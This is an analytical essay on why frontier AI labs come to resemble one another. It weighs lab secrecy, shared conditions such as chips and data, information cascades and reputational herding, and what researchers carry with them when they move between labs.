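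AI agents make broad access to a lab's code more dangerous. A huge, confusing repository may once have deterred thieves, but an agent can search it quickly. Yet agents are also more useful to a lab's own researchers when the agents can see all of its code, so a lab that wants AI to speed up its research has a growing reason to remove the internal access restrictions that protect its secrets.

Since then the labs have spent heavily on security. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Some of Anthropic's recruits watch its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter,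 and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information.

These hires and locked doors show that the labs think they have secrets worth protecting, but nobody has published figures on whether secrets now last longer. Many of the measures are also aimed at spies and hackers, while an American competitor can more easily learn secrets by hiring a researcher, and access controls do not stop researchers from changing employers. Dividing up secrets should help more, because people who know about only one project can take only that project's details to a new employer.

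But limiting which secrets each team knows may slow a lab's research, even if security checks do not. In the later version of Kokotajlo's toy model, a project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If the same is true of teams inside a lab, hiding ideas from colleagues slows the lab much as hoarding by labs slows the whole field. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

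Kokotajlo now wants labs to keep far fewer secrets. Axios' *First look* describes a 2026 proposal by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Under that policy, labs would keep written methods private for almost no time, and the leader would keep only its weights, its compute and its researchers' tacit knowledge.

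## The view that labs look alike because they face the same conditions

Rival labs may arrive at the same ideas independently, and so pursue similar strategies, because they have the same tools, background knowledge and problems.

### Why several people make the same discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. A famous example is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at nearly the same time. However, historians dispute whether Bell and Gray worked independently (Kang and Bekkers 2022, *The determinants of parallel invention*).

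In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) suggests that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers work on the problem. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley) adds that inventions made by only one person often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

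A list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count them, and the rates are low. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else got the result first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its results in one database, separate teams had done the same work on 2.9% of proteins. If an abandoned idea has a 3% chance each year that someone else will publish it, there is a 54% chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years.

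But more researchers work on ideas that look valuable. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it goes unpublished for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its most important ideas but little in the details.

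If AI research is like other science, common conditions can explain why labs make the same big bets much better than why they use the same small tricks. Several labs would probably have independently thought of training models to reason at length, because the potential reward was obvious. A small adjustment to one lab's training recipe might stay exclusive to that lab for years unless somebody leaked it. But AI labs' work overlaps much more than most scientists' does, so they probably rediscover both big ideas and small tricks faster.

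### Chips, text and targets

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's connections, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Yet deep networks gained wide acceptance only three decades after most of the necessary algorithms existed. Training them requires multiplying large matrices, which ordinary processors did badly until researchers turned to graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores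 and four GPUs.

Chips still make some ideas easier to try than others. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Hooker reports that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and is only worth making if people will use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that are already popular, which gives every lab that buys their chips the same reason to avoid methods that run badly on them. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

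More recent work applies the argument to language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that developers may keep improving transformers because they suit current chips, while neglecting text diffusion, an approach that typically refines a whole passage over several steps. Switching chips is also difficult because Nvidia's mature software keeps developers on its GPUs even when a competing chip has equal or better specifications, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Even a lab that switches may face much the same pressures, since Google's chips are also optimised for multiplying matrices.

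Transformers for images may be another case. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that early ones did worse than comparable networks designed for images when both learned from mid-sized collections of pictures, so they did not become popular by being better at every scale. The hardware lottery could explain their popularity, but so could a simpler account in which researchers copied a design that had worked well on text.

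Labs also share training data and targets. They all train on large parts of the public internet, and customers compare them on the same benchmarks, or standard tests. If three labs score badly on a popular coding test, each has a reason to work on coding, even if it knows nothing about the others' plans. Investors may also encourage labs to pursue the same targets, because a lab that spends two years on an unusual method may have no scores to show them during that time. But investors' influence is hard to measure, and some investors fund labs that take a different approach, as Sutskever's company shows.

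These conditions have not made the models identical. *Efficient Large Language Models with Zero-Shot Adjustable Acceleration* (2025) finds that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and the much older GPT-2 share the same basic transformer structure. But *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines 59 publicly documented releases from 14 model families, finds growing variety in attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier text as it writes. Designs that mix two or more kinds of attention or memory made up none of the 6 classifiable releases from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Some developers reversed course, including MiniMax, which went from a mixed design to a conventional one and then to a different mixture.

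All eleven strong open-weight models in the survey can still look up individual pieces of earlier text, so the problem may require some form of this ability. Otherwise, developers with similar chips, data and benchmarks have chosen quite different designs. The survey covers only models whose designs are public, so closed labs may be more or less alike than these developers.

### Telling common causes from copying

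If labs copy one another, they should become more alike after contact, such as a staff move or a disclosure. Suppose 40% of two labs' projects overlap before a researcher moves between them, and 50% overlap a year later. If the overlap between labs that exchanged nobody rose from 40% to 47% over the same year, only three of the ten points can be attributed to the move. Even those three may have another cause, because the second lab may have hired the researcher after deciding to enter the first lab's field.

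Kang and Bekkers ran a version of this test on engineers who develop mobile phone standards. Their companies receive the same documents after each standards meeting, and public attendance lists show which engineers were there. The study used software to score the similarity of about 64 million pairs of patent applications on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.61. Pairs that companies filed after the same meeting scored only 0.001 to 0.003 higher than other pairs. When inventors of both applications had attended the meeting, the difference was about 0.02.

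Patent examiners cited one application as an obstacle to the other in only about one pair in 10,000. Filing after the same meeting added roughly one more pair in 10,000, and attending it added one or two. Both increases are large relative to the initial rate. The study supports the idea that personal contact matters more than shared documents, but engineers who attend the same meetings probably also specialise in the same problems, which would make their patents more alike even if they never spoke.

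*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) avoids that difficulty with a controlled experiment. It trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 200 records of Anthropic's Claude carrying out tasks with tools. On one measure of behaviour, the model became more like Claude and slightly less like a DeepSeek model that played no part in the training. On another measure, it became more like both, by nearly the same amount. Someone who used only the second measure and compared the model only with DeepSeek's might have concluded that it had copied DeepSeek.

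Disclosure can also reduce duplication. Clancy describes a study of the US patent office's move to publish applications after 18 months, often years earlier than before. Later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%, presumably because some inventors dropped ideas they could no longer own. AI labs have less reason to drop an idea when a rival publishes it, because they can usually adopt the rival's method. Still, two labs may learn a lot from each other without becoming more alike.

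Outsiders could run the test on AI developers that publish their designs, by comparing successive models before and after a known staff move. For OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, they would need internal records of what each lab was working on and when.

### Shared mistakes and arbitrary details

If two labs both choose the best method, they may both be competent. A shared mistake, or a shared detail that could easily have been different, is stronger evidence that information passed between them.

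*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes hundreds of models made on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

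Random choice is too low a baseline. Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. And when the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree because they are right, which could explain part of the extra agreement among them.

One pair of models is much harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the models. Similar training text is very unlikely to produce such close agreement, so a direct connection seems likely, although we can't tell from the answers what it was.

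Researchers have found shared errors in other subjects too. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four rival developers' models on the world's writing systems and found that they departed from the record in very similar ways, with average correlations above 0.9. The study attributes this to the text all the models learned from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasts of 568 events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which makes almost any forecasters look alike. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

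Shared mistakes are therefore good evidence that models have something in common, but they seldom show whether the models learned from the same public text or one model's outputs were in another's training data. They are also weak evidence that labs share a strategy, because two labs could train on the same websites, and so produce models with the same false beliefs, while pursuing very different research.

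Design details are closer to what the labs decide. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both used three layers that compress earlier text into a running summary for every layer that can look up individual pieces of that text. Both companies may have tried several ratios and found that three to one worked best, even though it looks arbitrary. The kind of summary layer is better evidence of whether one lab borrowed from another. Alibaba and Moonshot used different kinds, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash used the kind Moonshot had described publicly in 2025, and in nearly the same proportion, 34 layers to 11. Z.ai almost certainly took the idea from Moonshot's publication.

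### Groups without contact

If common conditions are enough to make groups converge, groups that cannot communicate should converge too. The closest historical tests suggest that they often diverge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and conferences between the two sides largely ended. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Paper titles from the two sides also grew less similar every year until the war ended, and did not fully converge again afterwards.

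American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the common-cause view, which holds that everyone would have reached the same results anyway. But war also changed what each country needed from its scientists, so some of the divergence may have come from different conditions. The two sides may also have shared more of their most important results than of their lesser ones.

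No frontier lab is isolated enough for a clean test of this view, since even the most secretive lab can read the others' papers. The best substitute would be dated internal documents, perhaps from court cases, showing that two labs began the same project before either could have heard of the other's. Labs start many projects, so a few such coincidences would prove little. Researchers would also need to count the secret projects that no other lab had thought of.

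### Conditions that copying created

Common causes and copying overlap as explanations for why labs look alike, because publication created many of the conditions that labs now share. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published findings on how predictably language models improved with size, and other labs could then plan around them. A benchmark becomes a common target only after somebody releases it and developers begin reporting their scores.

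Chips have a similar history. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that hardware guides research but that researchers also influence hardware design, which tends to follow the dominant approach. After Google published the transformer and other developers adopted it, chip makers had a reason to design for it, which made it even more attractive to developers. If Google had kept the transformer secret, labs today might be training different kinds of models on different chips.

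## The view that copying makes labs herd

Labs might also converge on the same research direction because each sees what the others are doing and sets aside its own evidence. Two papers from 1992 show that sensible people can behave this way.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who arrive one at a time and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip, all of equal quality. Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons exactly as she did. All 100 people end up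 in A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an "informational cascade" in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People in a cascade rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before them.

### A cascade worked through

Their model applies easily to AI labs. Suppose labs choose one after another between research directions A and B, one of which is better. At the start, each is equally likely to be the better one. Each lab's private experiments point to the better direction 70% of the time. Each lab can see which directions the earlier labs chose, but not their experiments. A lab that finds the two directions equally promising tosses a coin.

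1. The first lab follows its own experiments. Say it chooses A. Every other lab now knows that its experiments favoured A.
2. If the second lab's experiments also favour A, it chooses A. If they favour B, the two sets of results cancel out, and it tosses the coin.
3. Suppose the third lab sees that both earlier labs chose A. If A is better, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595, because the second lab either had results for A or had results for B and lost the coin toss. If B is better, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%.
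4. The third lab's own experiments now favour B. They would do so 30% of the time if A were better and 70% of the time if B were. The chance that A is better falls to (0.595 × 0.3) ÷ (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7), or about 57%. A is still the better bet, so the third lab chooses A whatever its experiments found.
5. The fourth lab knows this, so it learns nothing from the third lab's choice and faces the same decision. So does every lab after it.

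If the first two labs choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third lab is in the same position as the first. But a cascade has begun in 79% of cases after two labs have chosen, and in 96% after four.

Many cascades go the wrong way. If p is the chance that a lab's own experiments are right, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)], or about 25% when p is 0.7. A lab that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so the hundredth lab, with 99 rivals to learn from, does only slightly better than a lab working alone. If labs pooled their experiments and went with the majority, 21 labs would be enough to cut the error below 3%.

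For five labs, the model gives these results:

| What each lab can see | Chance that the fifth lab chooses the worse direction | Chance that all five labs do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rivals | 30% | 0.24% |
| Earlier labs' choices | 25% | 19.5% |
| Earlier labs' choices and experiments | 16% | 6.5% |

Seeing its rivals' choices helps the fifth lab a little but makes the whole field about eighty times as likely to miss the better direction. Banerjee calls the underlying problem a "herd externality", because someone who joins the crowd hides her own evidence from everyone who chooses after her. People who did not yet know when their turn would come might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

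### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the evidence of the first few labs, however many others join later. In the example, if somebody published a test that favours B and is right only 60% of the time, a lab whose own experiments also favour B would put A's chances at 47% and choose B, even if twenty labs had already chosen A. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens when 1,000 people choose in turn and each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, 81% of cascades lead to the right choice. With an average of ten pieces of public evidence, each no better than one person's private evidence, 98% do.

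They give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could choose a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share growing it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

Other causes of conformity are more durable than cascades. When labs share chips and software, for example, each new user gives the next lab more reason to use them. A sudden change of direction across the industry after minor news would therefore suggest that the labs had been in a cascade. The rapid spread of reasoning models isn't evidence of this kind, because o1 was major news.

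Weak public evidence can also do harm if it comes too early. Suppose a faint rumour favours A before any lab has chosen, so that labs choose A whenever their evidence is evenly balanced, as the diners did. If the first lab chooses A, all the others follow, whereas a cascade towards B needs two labs in a row to choose B. The chance that the labs settle on the worse direction rises from 25% to 38% if the rumour is wrong and falls to 11% if it is right. A rumour barely better than a guess therefore leaves the average chance of error about the same, but strongly influences which direction the labs choose.

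### Failing in company

Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputation in the labour market. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that this concern sometimes leads managers to ignore important private information and make the same investments as others. A manager whose investment fails looks less incompetent if other managers' investments failed too, because the failure can be blamed on bad luck.

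Suppose half of all research heads are good and half are bad, and nobody, including the research heads, knows who is good. The good ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while a bad one's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Two research heads each choose a direction, and an observer assumes that both followed their own evidence. If they back the same direction and it fails, the observer will put the chance that the second is good at 46%, compared with 13% if the second fails alone. If the second succeeds, the estimate is 65% when the first backed the same direction and 53% when the first did not. Agreement raises the estimate in both cases because good research heads see the same evidence. The second therefore looks better to the observer by copying the first, whichever direction turns out to be better.

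In this example, the good research heads see the same evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* shows that, except in special cases, reputational herding does not require such correlated evidence, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. Managers who want to look right have a reason to back whichever option earlier choices have made look likely to succeed.

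Publishing more results may not prevent this kind of herding. A research head could be fairly sure that B is better and still choose A, because if B failed, having been the only one to choose it would badly damage their reputation. The incentive is probably stronger in an industry where people change employers often, since their next job depends on what outsiders think of them.

### How well the model fits AI labs

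A cascade requires that labs see their rivals' choices but not the evidence behind those choices. This condition fits the leading American labs fairly well, because they have stopped publishing most of their advances but cannot hide what they sell or whom they hire. It is a worse fit for the Chinese labs that publish their methods.

Herding also requires that labs have only a few options. As Bikhchandani and colleagues note, if people can choose from a continuous range, their behaviour generally converges on the right action. A lab with slight doubts about A would put slightly less of its compute into A, and its rivals could infer those doubts from the amount. But rivals rarely know how a lab divides its compute. Even Sutskever relied on Twitter posts when he told Patel that labs now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Rivals see something closer to a short list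 of headline bets.

The third condition is that no lab's private evidence can be strong enough to outweigh everyone else's choices. Sutskever's account suggests that a lab can test an unpopular idea with fairly little compute. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that developers adopted the transformer widely only after it had been shown to work with more and more compute, and asked how Sutskever's company would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer and which would fail at a larger size. If Patel is right, small experiments leave enough doubt for a cascade to begin. Private evidence is probably strong enough to prevent cascades over minor changes to a training recipe, which a lab can test in days, but not over projects that take a year and a large share of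 its compute.

Cascades are also less likely among AI labs than in the model because labs choose repeatedly and can see how well their rivals' products work. A wrong cascade should last only until some lab's results show that it is wrong, although that may take years if nobody is trying the alternative.

Second, a lab's reward in the model does not depend on how many others made the same choice. If the labs that chose the better direction instead split a fixed prize, a second lab with evidence for B would no longer toss a coin after the first chose A. It would choose B, because the odds are even and it would not have to share the prize. Two labs that chose A must then both have had evidence for A, so a third lab with evidence for B would put A's chances at 70%. Joining them would give it a 70% chance of a third of the prize, worth 23% of the prize on average. Going alone would give it a 30%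 chance of the whole prize, so it would choose B and reveal its evidence. In practice, a lab that arrives second with a similar AI model can still earn a great deal, so the incentive to be different is weaker than this.

### Revealing evidence and revealing choices

Different kinds of disclosure can have opposite effects on herding. A paper with full results lets rivals weigh the experiments themselves, which moves them from the second row of the table towards the third. A rumour that a competitor is betting on some method, or a hiring spree in one speciality, reveals only a choice. A product launch is in between, because it shows that a method worked but not which one, and some labs pursued wrong guesses about how o1 worked. A researcher who changes employer may bring the most useful evidence, because they may know of results that pointed against the popular choice, which a cascade hides.

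Secrecy could therefore make herding worse if it hides results but not plans. If a lab locks up its research documents but its staff gossip about what they are working on, rivals can copy its plans but have no way to judge them. Hiding the plans as well would reduce herding, because labs that knew nothing about one another would almost never all make the same mistake, though each would make more mistakes of its own.

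Publication is a weaker remedy than it appears in the table. Papers mostly report what worked, so a popular direction produces encouraging results while doubts about it go unpublished. Open sharing also leads labs to agree eventually, though usually on the better direction. LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that "if everyone is open, the field as a whole progresses faster". That may well be true even if open labs look more alike than secretive ones.

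### What insiders say

Three prominent researchers complained in 2025 and 2026 that AI companies were all doing the same thing. Their explanations differ, and only some of what they describe is herding.

Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", while paying researchers to come up with something new offers no such assurance. This could be reputational herding, but a cautious company might make the same choice if it had no rivals to copy. When Patel asked why different companies' models are so similar, Sutskever blamed pretraining on the same data, which is a common cause rather than copying. He thought reinforcement learning was beginning to make the models differ, because each company designs its own training tasks.

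Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company in November 2025 after 12 years to found AMI Labs. DT Next's *AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end* reprints a New York Times interview in which he described a "herd effect" where "everyone in Silicon Valley has to work on the same thing", namely large language models. He gave a fuller explanation at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. According to the paraphrase in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk deviating. His explanation directly links staff moves to labs' similar strategies, but he gave no example of a lab that changed direction because of someone it hired.

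Meta may be an example of herding. LeCun's team there worked on systems that predict the results of their own actions, which he thinks language models cannot do. French Tech Journal reports that in 2025 Meta created a group to connect its research lab with its language-model developers, and that the lab ended up working toward the group's short-term goals. Olson's Bloomberg opinion column *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (2025) describes Meta as desperate to catch up with the herd by cloning ChatGPT. But Meta had a good reason to follow its rivals, because its own language model, Llama 4, had disappointed outside researchers while competing models were doing well.

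Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, now helps run Tokyo's Sakana AI. In an October 2025 talk, *How Competition Is Stifling AI Breakthroughs*, he argued that more money and talent had narrowed AI research. He said that investors want returns, and that anyone doing standard research has to assume "three or four other groups" are doing something very similar. He doubted that star researchers on a million dollars a year feel free to try their wilder ideas, since they have to prove they are worth the money. Jones's account is the closest of the three to reputational herding.

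Jones also gave an example of what narrow research can miss. Just before the transformer appeared, researchers were publishing many papers on small changes to recurrent neural networks, the standard design for language at the time. The transformer made much of that work feel pointless. Jones feared that the field was repeating the mistake, and had decided to spend far less of his time on transformers. But the earlier researchers shared their results openly, so the example also shows that a field can crowd into one direction even when it publishes its work. The same open field produced the transformer, from a team at Google that Jones remembers as free of pressure from management.

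Like Sutskever, LeCun and Jones have a financial interest in their accounts, because their companies offer an alternative to the mainstream. All three are also well placed to know what large labs work on. But none of them describes a lab that had good evidence for a different direction and dropped it because its rivals had chosen otherwise, which is what would happen in a cascade.

### Following a method that works

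Labs that adopt a method because they have seen it succeed are using the available evidence, which is not herding in the economists' sense. OpenAI's published findings on scaling, for example, let other labs judge the method without inferring anything from their rivals' choices. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of AI models, answered LeCun in the same New York Times article that progress was not slowing down, and it has not slowed since. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agreed with LeCun that current methods do not lead to true intelligence, but pointed out that they were increasingly useful and that LeCun's alternatives were unproven.

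Jones accepts part of this reply. He said transformers may be so good that they "stopped us from looking for better". Ending the search may be a mistake, but it is also a reasonable response to success. In a later article on the Japanese bank MUFG's website, he said he had not become "anti-Transformer" and that coding agents were still making major advances.

The reply explains why labs use the popular method, but it doesn't address whether they search enough for a better one. Labs can learn little from the success of transformers about a design that nobody has tried at scale, and they won't learn more if they all work on transformers. Each lab would rather let a rival pay for the search and then copy whatever succeeds. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same temptation among people who can delay their choice, since each has a reason to let somebody else go first. Labs can resist this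 temptation, as Sutskever's company has by raising $3 billion to try a different approach. Sutskever says the larger labs spend much of their extra money on running their products, so his company's research budget is closer to theirs than it looks.

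## How much know-how a researcher carries to a rival

A lab can hire a researcher who worked on a method elsewhere instead of developing it independently. How much the lab gains depends on what that person remembers and may legally share, and on whether the knowledge is useful without the old lab's software and colleagues.

### What goes with the person

Court papers occasionally show what an engineer at an AI lab might be able to tell a rival. In 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued OpenAI over Xuechen Li, a senior engineer responsible for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model, who had given OpenAI a presentation while applying for a job there. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, xAI alleged that Li's slides covered its training recipes, which recipes had worked best, and the problems it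 had run into. Experienced researchers know this kind of information from memory.

Knowledge of failed experiments is probably the easiest know-how for a rival to use. Suppose a lab has forty plausible ideas, four of which work, and can test one a week. If it tests them in random order, it needs about 33 weeks on average to find all four. A recruit who remembers that twenty of the ideas failed elsewhere can pass this on, perhaps in a single conversation, and cut the average to about 17 weeks.

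A recruit who tells a new lab about twenty ideas that failed at the old one saves it months of work, but also makes the two labs' searches more alike, because neither will try those ideas again. That is a mistake if the old lab tested some of them badly. If one idea in ten is sound, and a sound idea has an even chance of failing its test, then twenty failures will include about one sound idea. The recruit may therefore steer the new lab away from a good idea that its rival missed.

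Judgement about untested ideas matters most when tests are expensive. Suppose twenty ideas look good in small experiments, two of them would work at full size, and the lab can afford three full-size tests. If it picks at random, it has a 28% chance of finding at least one that works. A recruit who can rule out half of the ideas that wouldn't work raises this to 49%. This judgement comes from years of watching what worked at the old lab, so it may also favour the old lab's approach.

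Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists judgement and experience of running enormous experiments among the things that top researchers bring beyond what is in papers or code. Very few people have that experience, because very few companies can afford the experiments. Someone who has managed a training run across thousands of chips can help a rival do the same, whatever the rival has decided to train. This skill can help the rival catch up without making the two labs' research directions any more similar.

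Finally, a well-known researcher can bring colleagues. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Three people who have worked together can check one another's memories and divide the work as they used to. By August, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made the program famous, had left DeepMind, though not all for the same place.

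Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, had announced a move to OpenAI a day or two before Jumper's announcement. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at his startup, Character.ai. Shazeer's move looks more likely than Jumper's to align rivals' strategies, because a co-leader of Gemini would know which approaches to language models Google was pursuing and which it had dropped, while Jumper is best known for his work on proteins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what, if anything, it changed as a result.

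### What stays behind

Researchers must keep a lab's secrets after they leave, but they may use their general skill and experience. The line between the two is hard to enforce. A recruit who says "we tried that at 10,000 chips and it diverged" may be breaking a contract. But the recruit can argue against the idea in a planning meeting, or work on something else, without giving the reason. The new lab gets much of the benefit either way, but it cannot check the evidence, so it may follow its rival's conclusions on trust.

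In a large team, each person also knows only part of the method. Suppose a lab has twenty important secrets and each researcher knows three. One departure exposes 15% of the secrets. If eight people leave for the same rival and each knows a random three, together they know about 73%. Real groups probably know less, since people who leave together have often worked on the same project. Dividing up secrets, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, therefore protects a lab well against one departure but poorly against several people leaving for the same rival.

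Code, data and infrastructure stay behind when a researcher leaves, unless somebody steals them. She may remember a recipe that depended on software she didn't write, or on settings that colleagues tuned for Google's own chips. Rebuilding those parts takes time, and the recipe may behave differently on other hardware.

A departure can also hurt the old lab more than it helps the new one. Axios points out that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that work together for long periods, so frequent departures interrupt projects. If a leading lab loses the only person who understood part of its system, its lead may shrink even though its rival has learned little.

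### How many people move, and where

The best recent data come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical talent. Nolan describes its August 2026 analysis of public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but not managers, executives or interns. It may have missed people who keep quiet about their jobs, and frontier labs presumably employ many of them.

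| Lab | Arrivals for each departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, but by a much smaller ratio than before. Of those who left in the twelve months to August 2026, 60% went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the others left to found companies.

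The ratios exaggerate the differences in how well labs keep people, because a fast-growing lab hires many people for each one it loses. If two labs each lost 10% of their staff in a year, but one grew by 150% and the other by 25%, their ratios of hires to departures would be 16 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 partly reflects its growth.

Zeki also found that specialists in language models and in systems that handle several media made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its joiners. Nolan calls this a net loss, which is true of their share of the staff but probably not of their number. At two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and 200 joiners about 31, a gain of about 12. However, new recruits can't replace what the leavers knew about Gemini.

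Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing at DeepMind, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. If they are right, DeepMind kept some methods out of papers but lost some of the people who knew them. Current and former staff gave other reasons, including large cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

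The direction of researchers' moves matters as much as their number, because a lab's lead shrinks when its staff leave for a laggard and grows when the laggard's staff join it. In 2025 the flow strongly favoured Anthropic. The venture-capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Anthropic was smaller and so had fewer people to lose, but the gap was wide enough that it probably learned more from its rivals' former staff than they learned from Anthropic's.

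There is no reason to expect staff moves to narrow the gaps between labs. Researchers weigh each lab's prospects when they choose an employer, as Axios notes, and a lab that is ahead can attract the people who would otherwise help its rivals catch up. Even so, a lab can lose many well-known people and stay competitive, as Google's recovery in the autumn of 2026 shows.

### Meta's hiring drive

After its Llama 4 model disappointed in 2025, Meta tried to return to the frontier by recruiting heavily from its rivals. It set up a superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It hired Shengjia Zhao and Trapit Bansal from OpenAI. Zhao had worked on ChatGPT and became the new lab's chief scientist, and Bansal had worked on the reasoning model o1. Meta also hired the chief executive of Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence.

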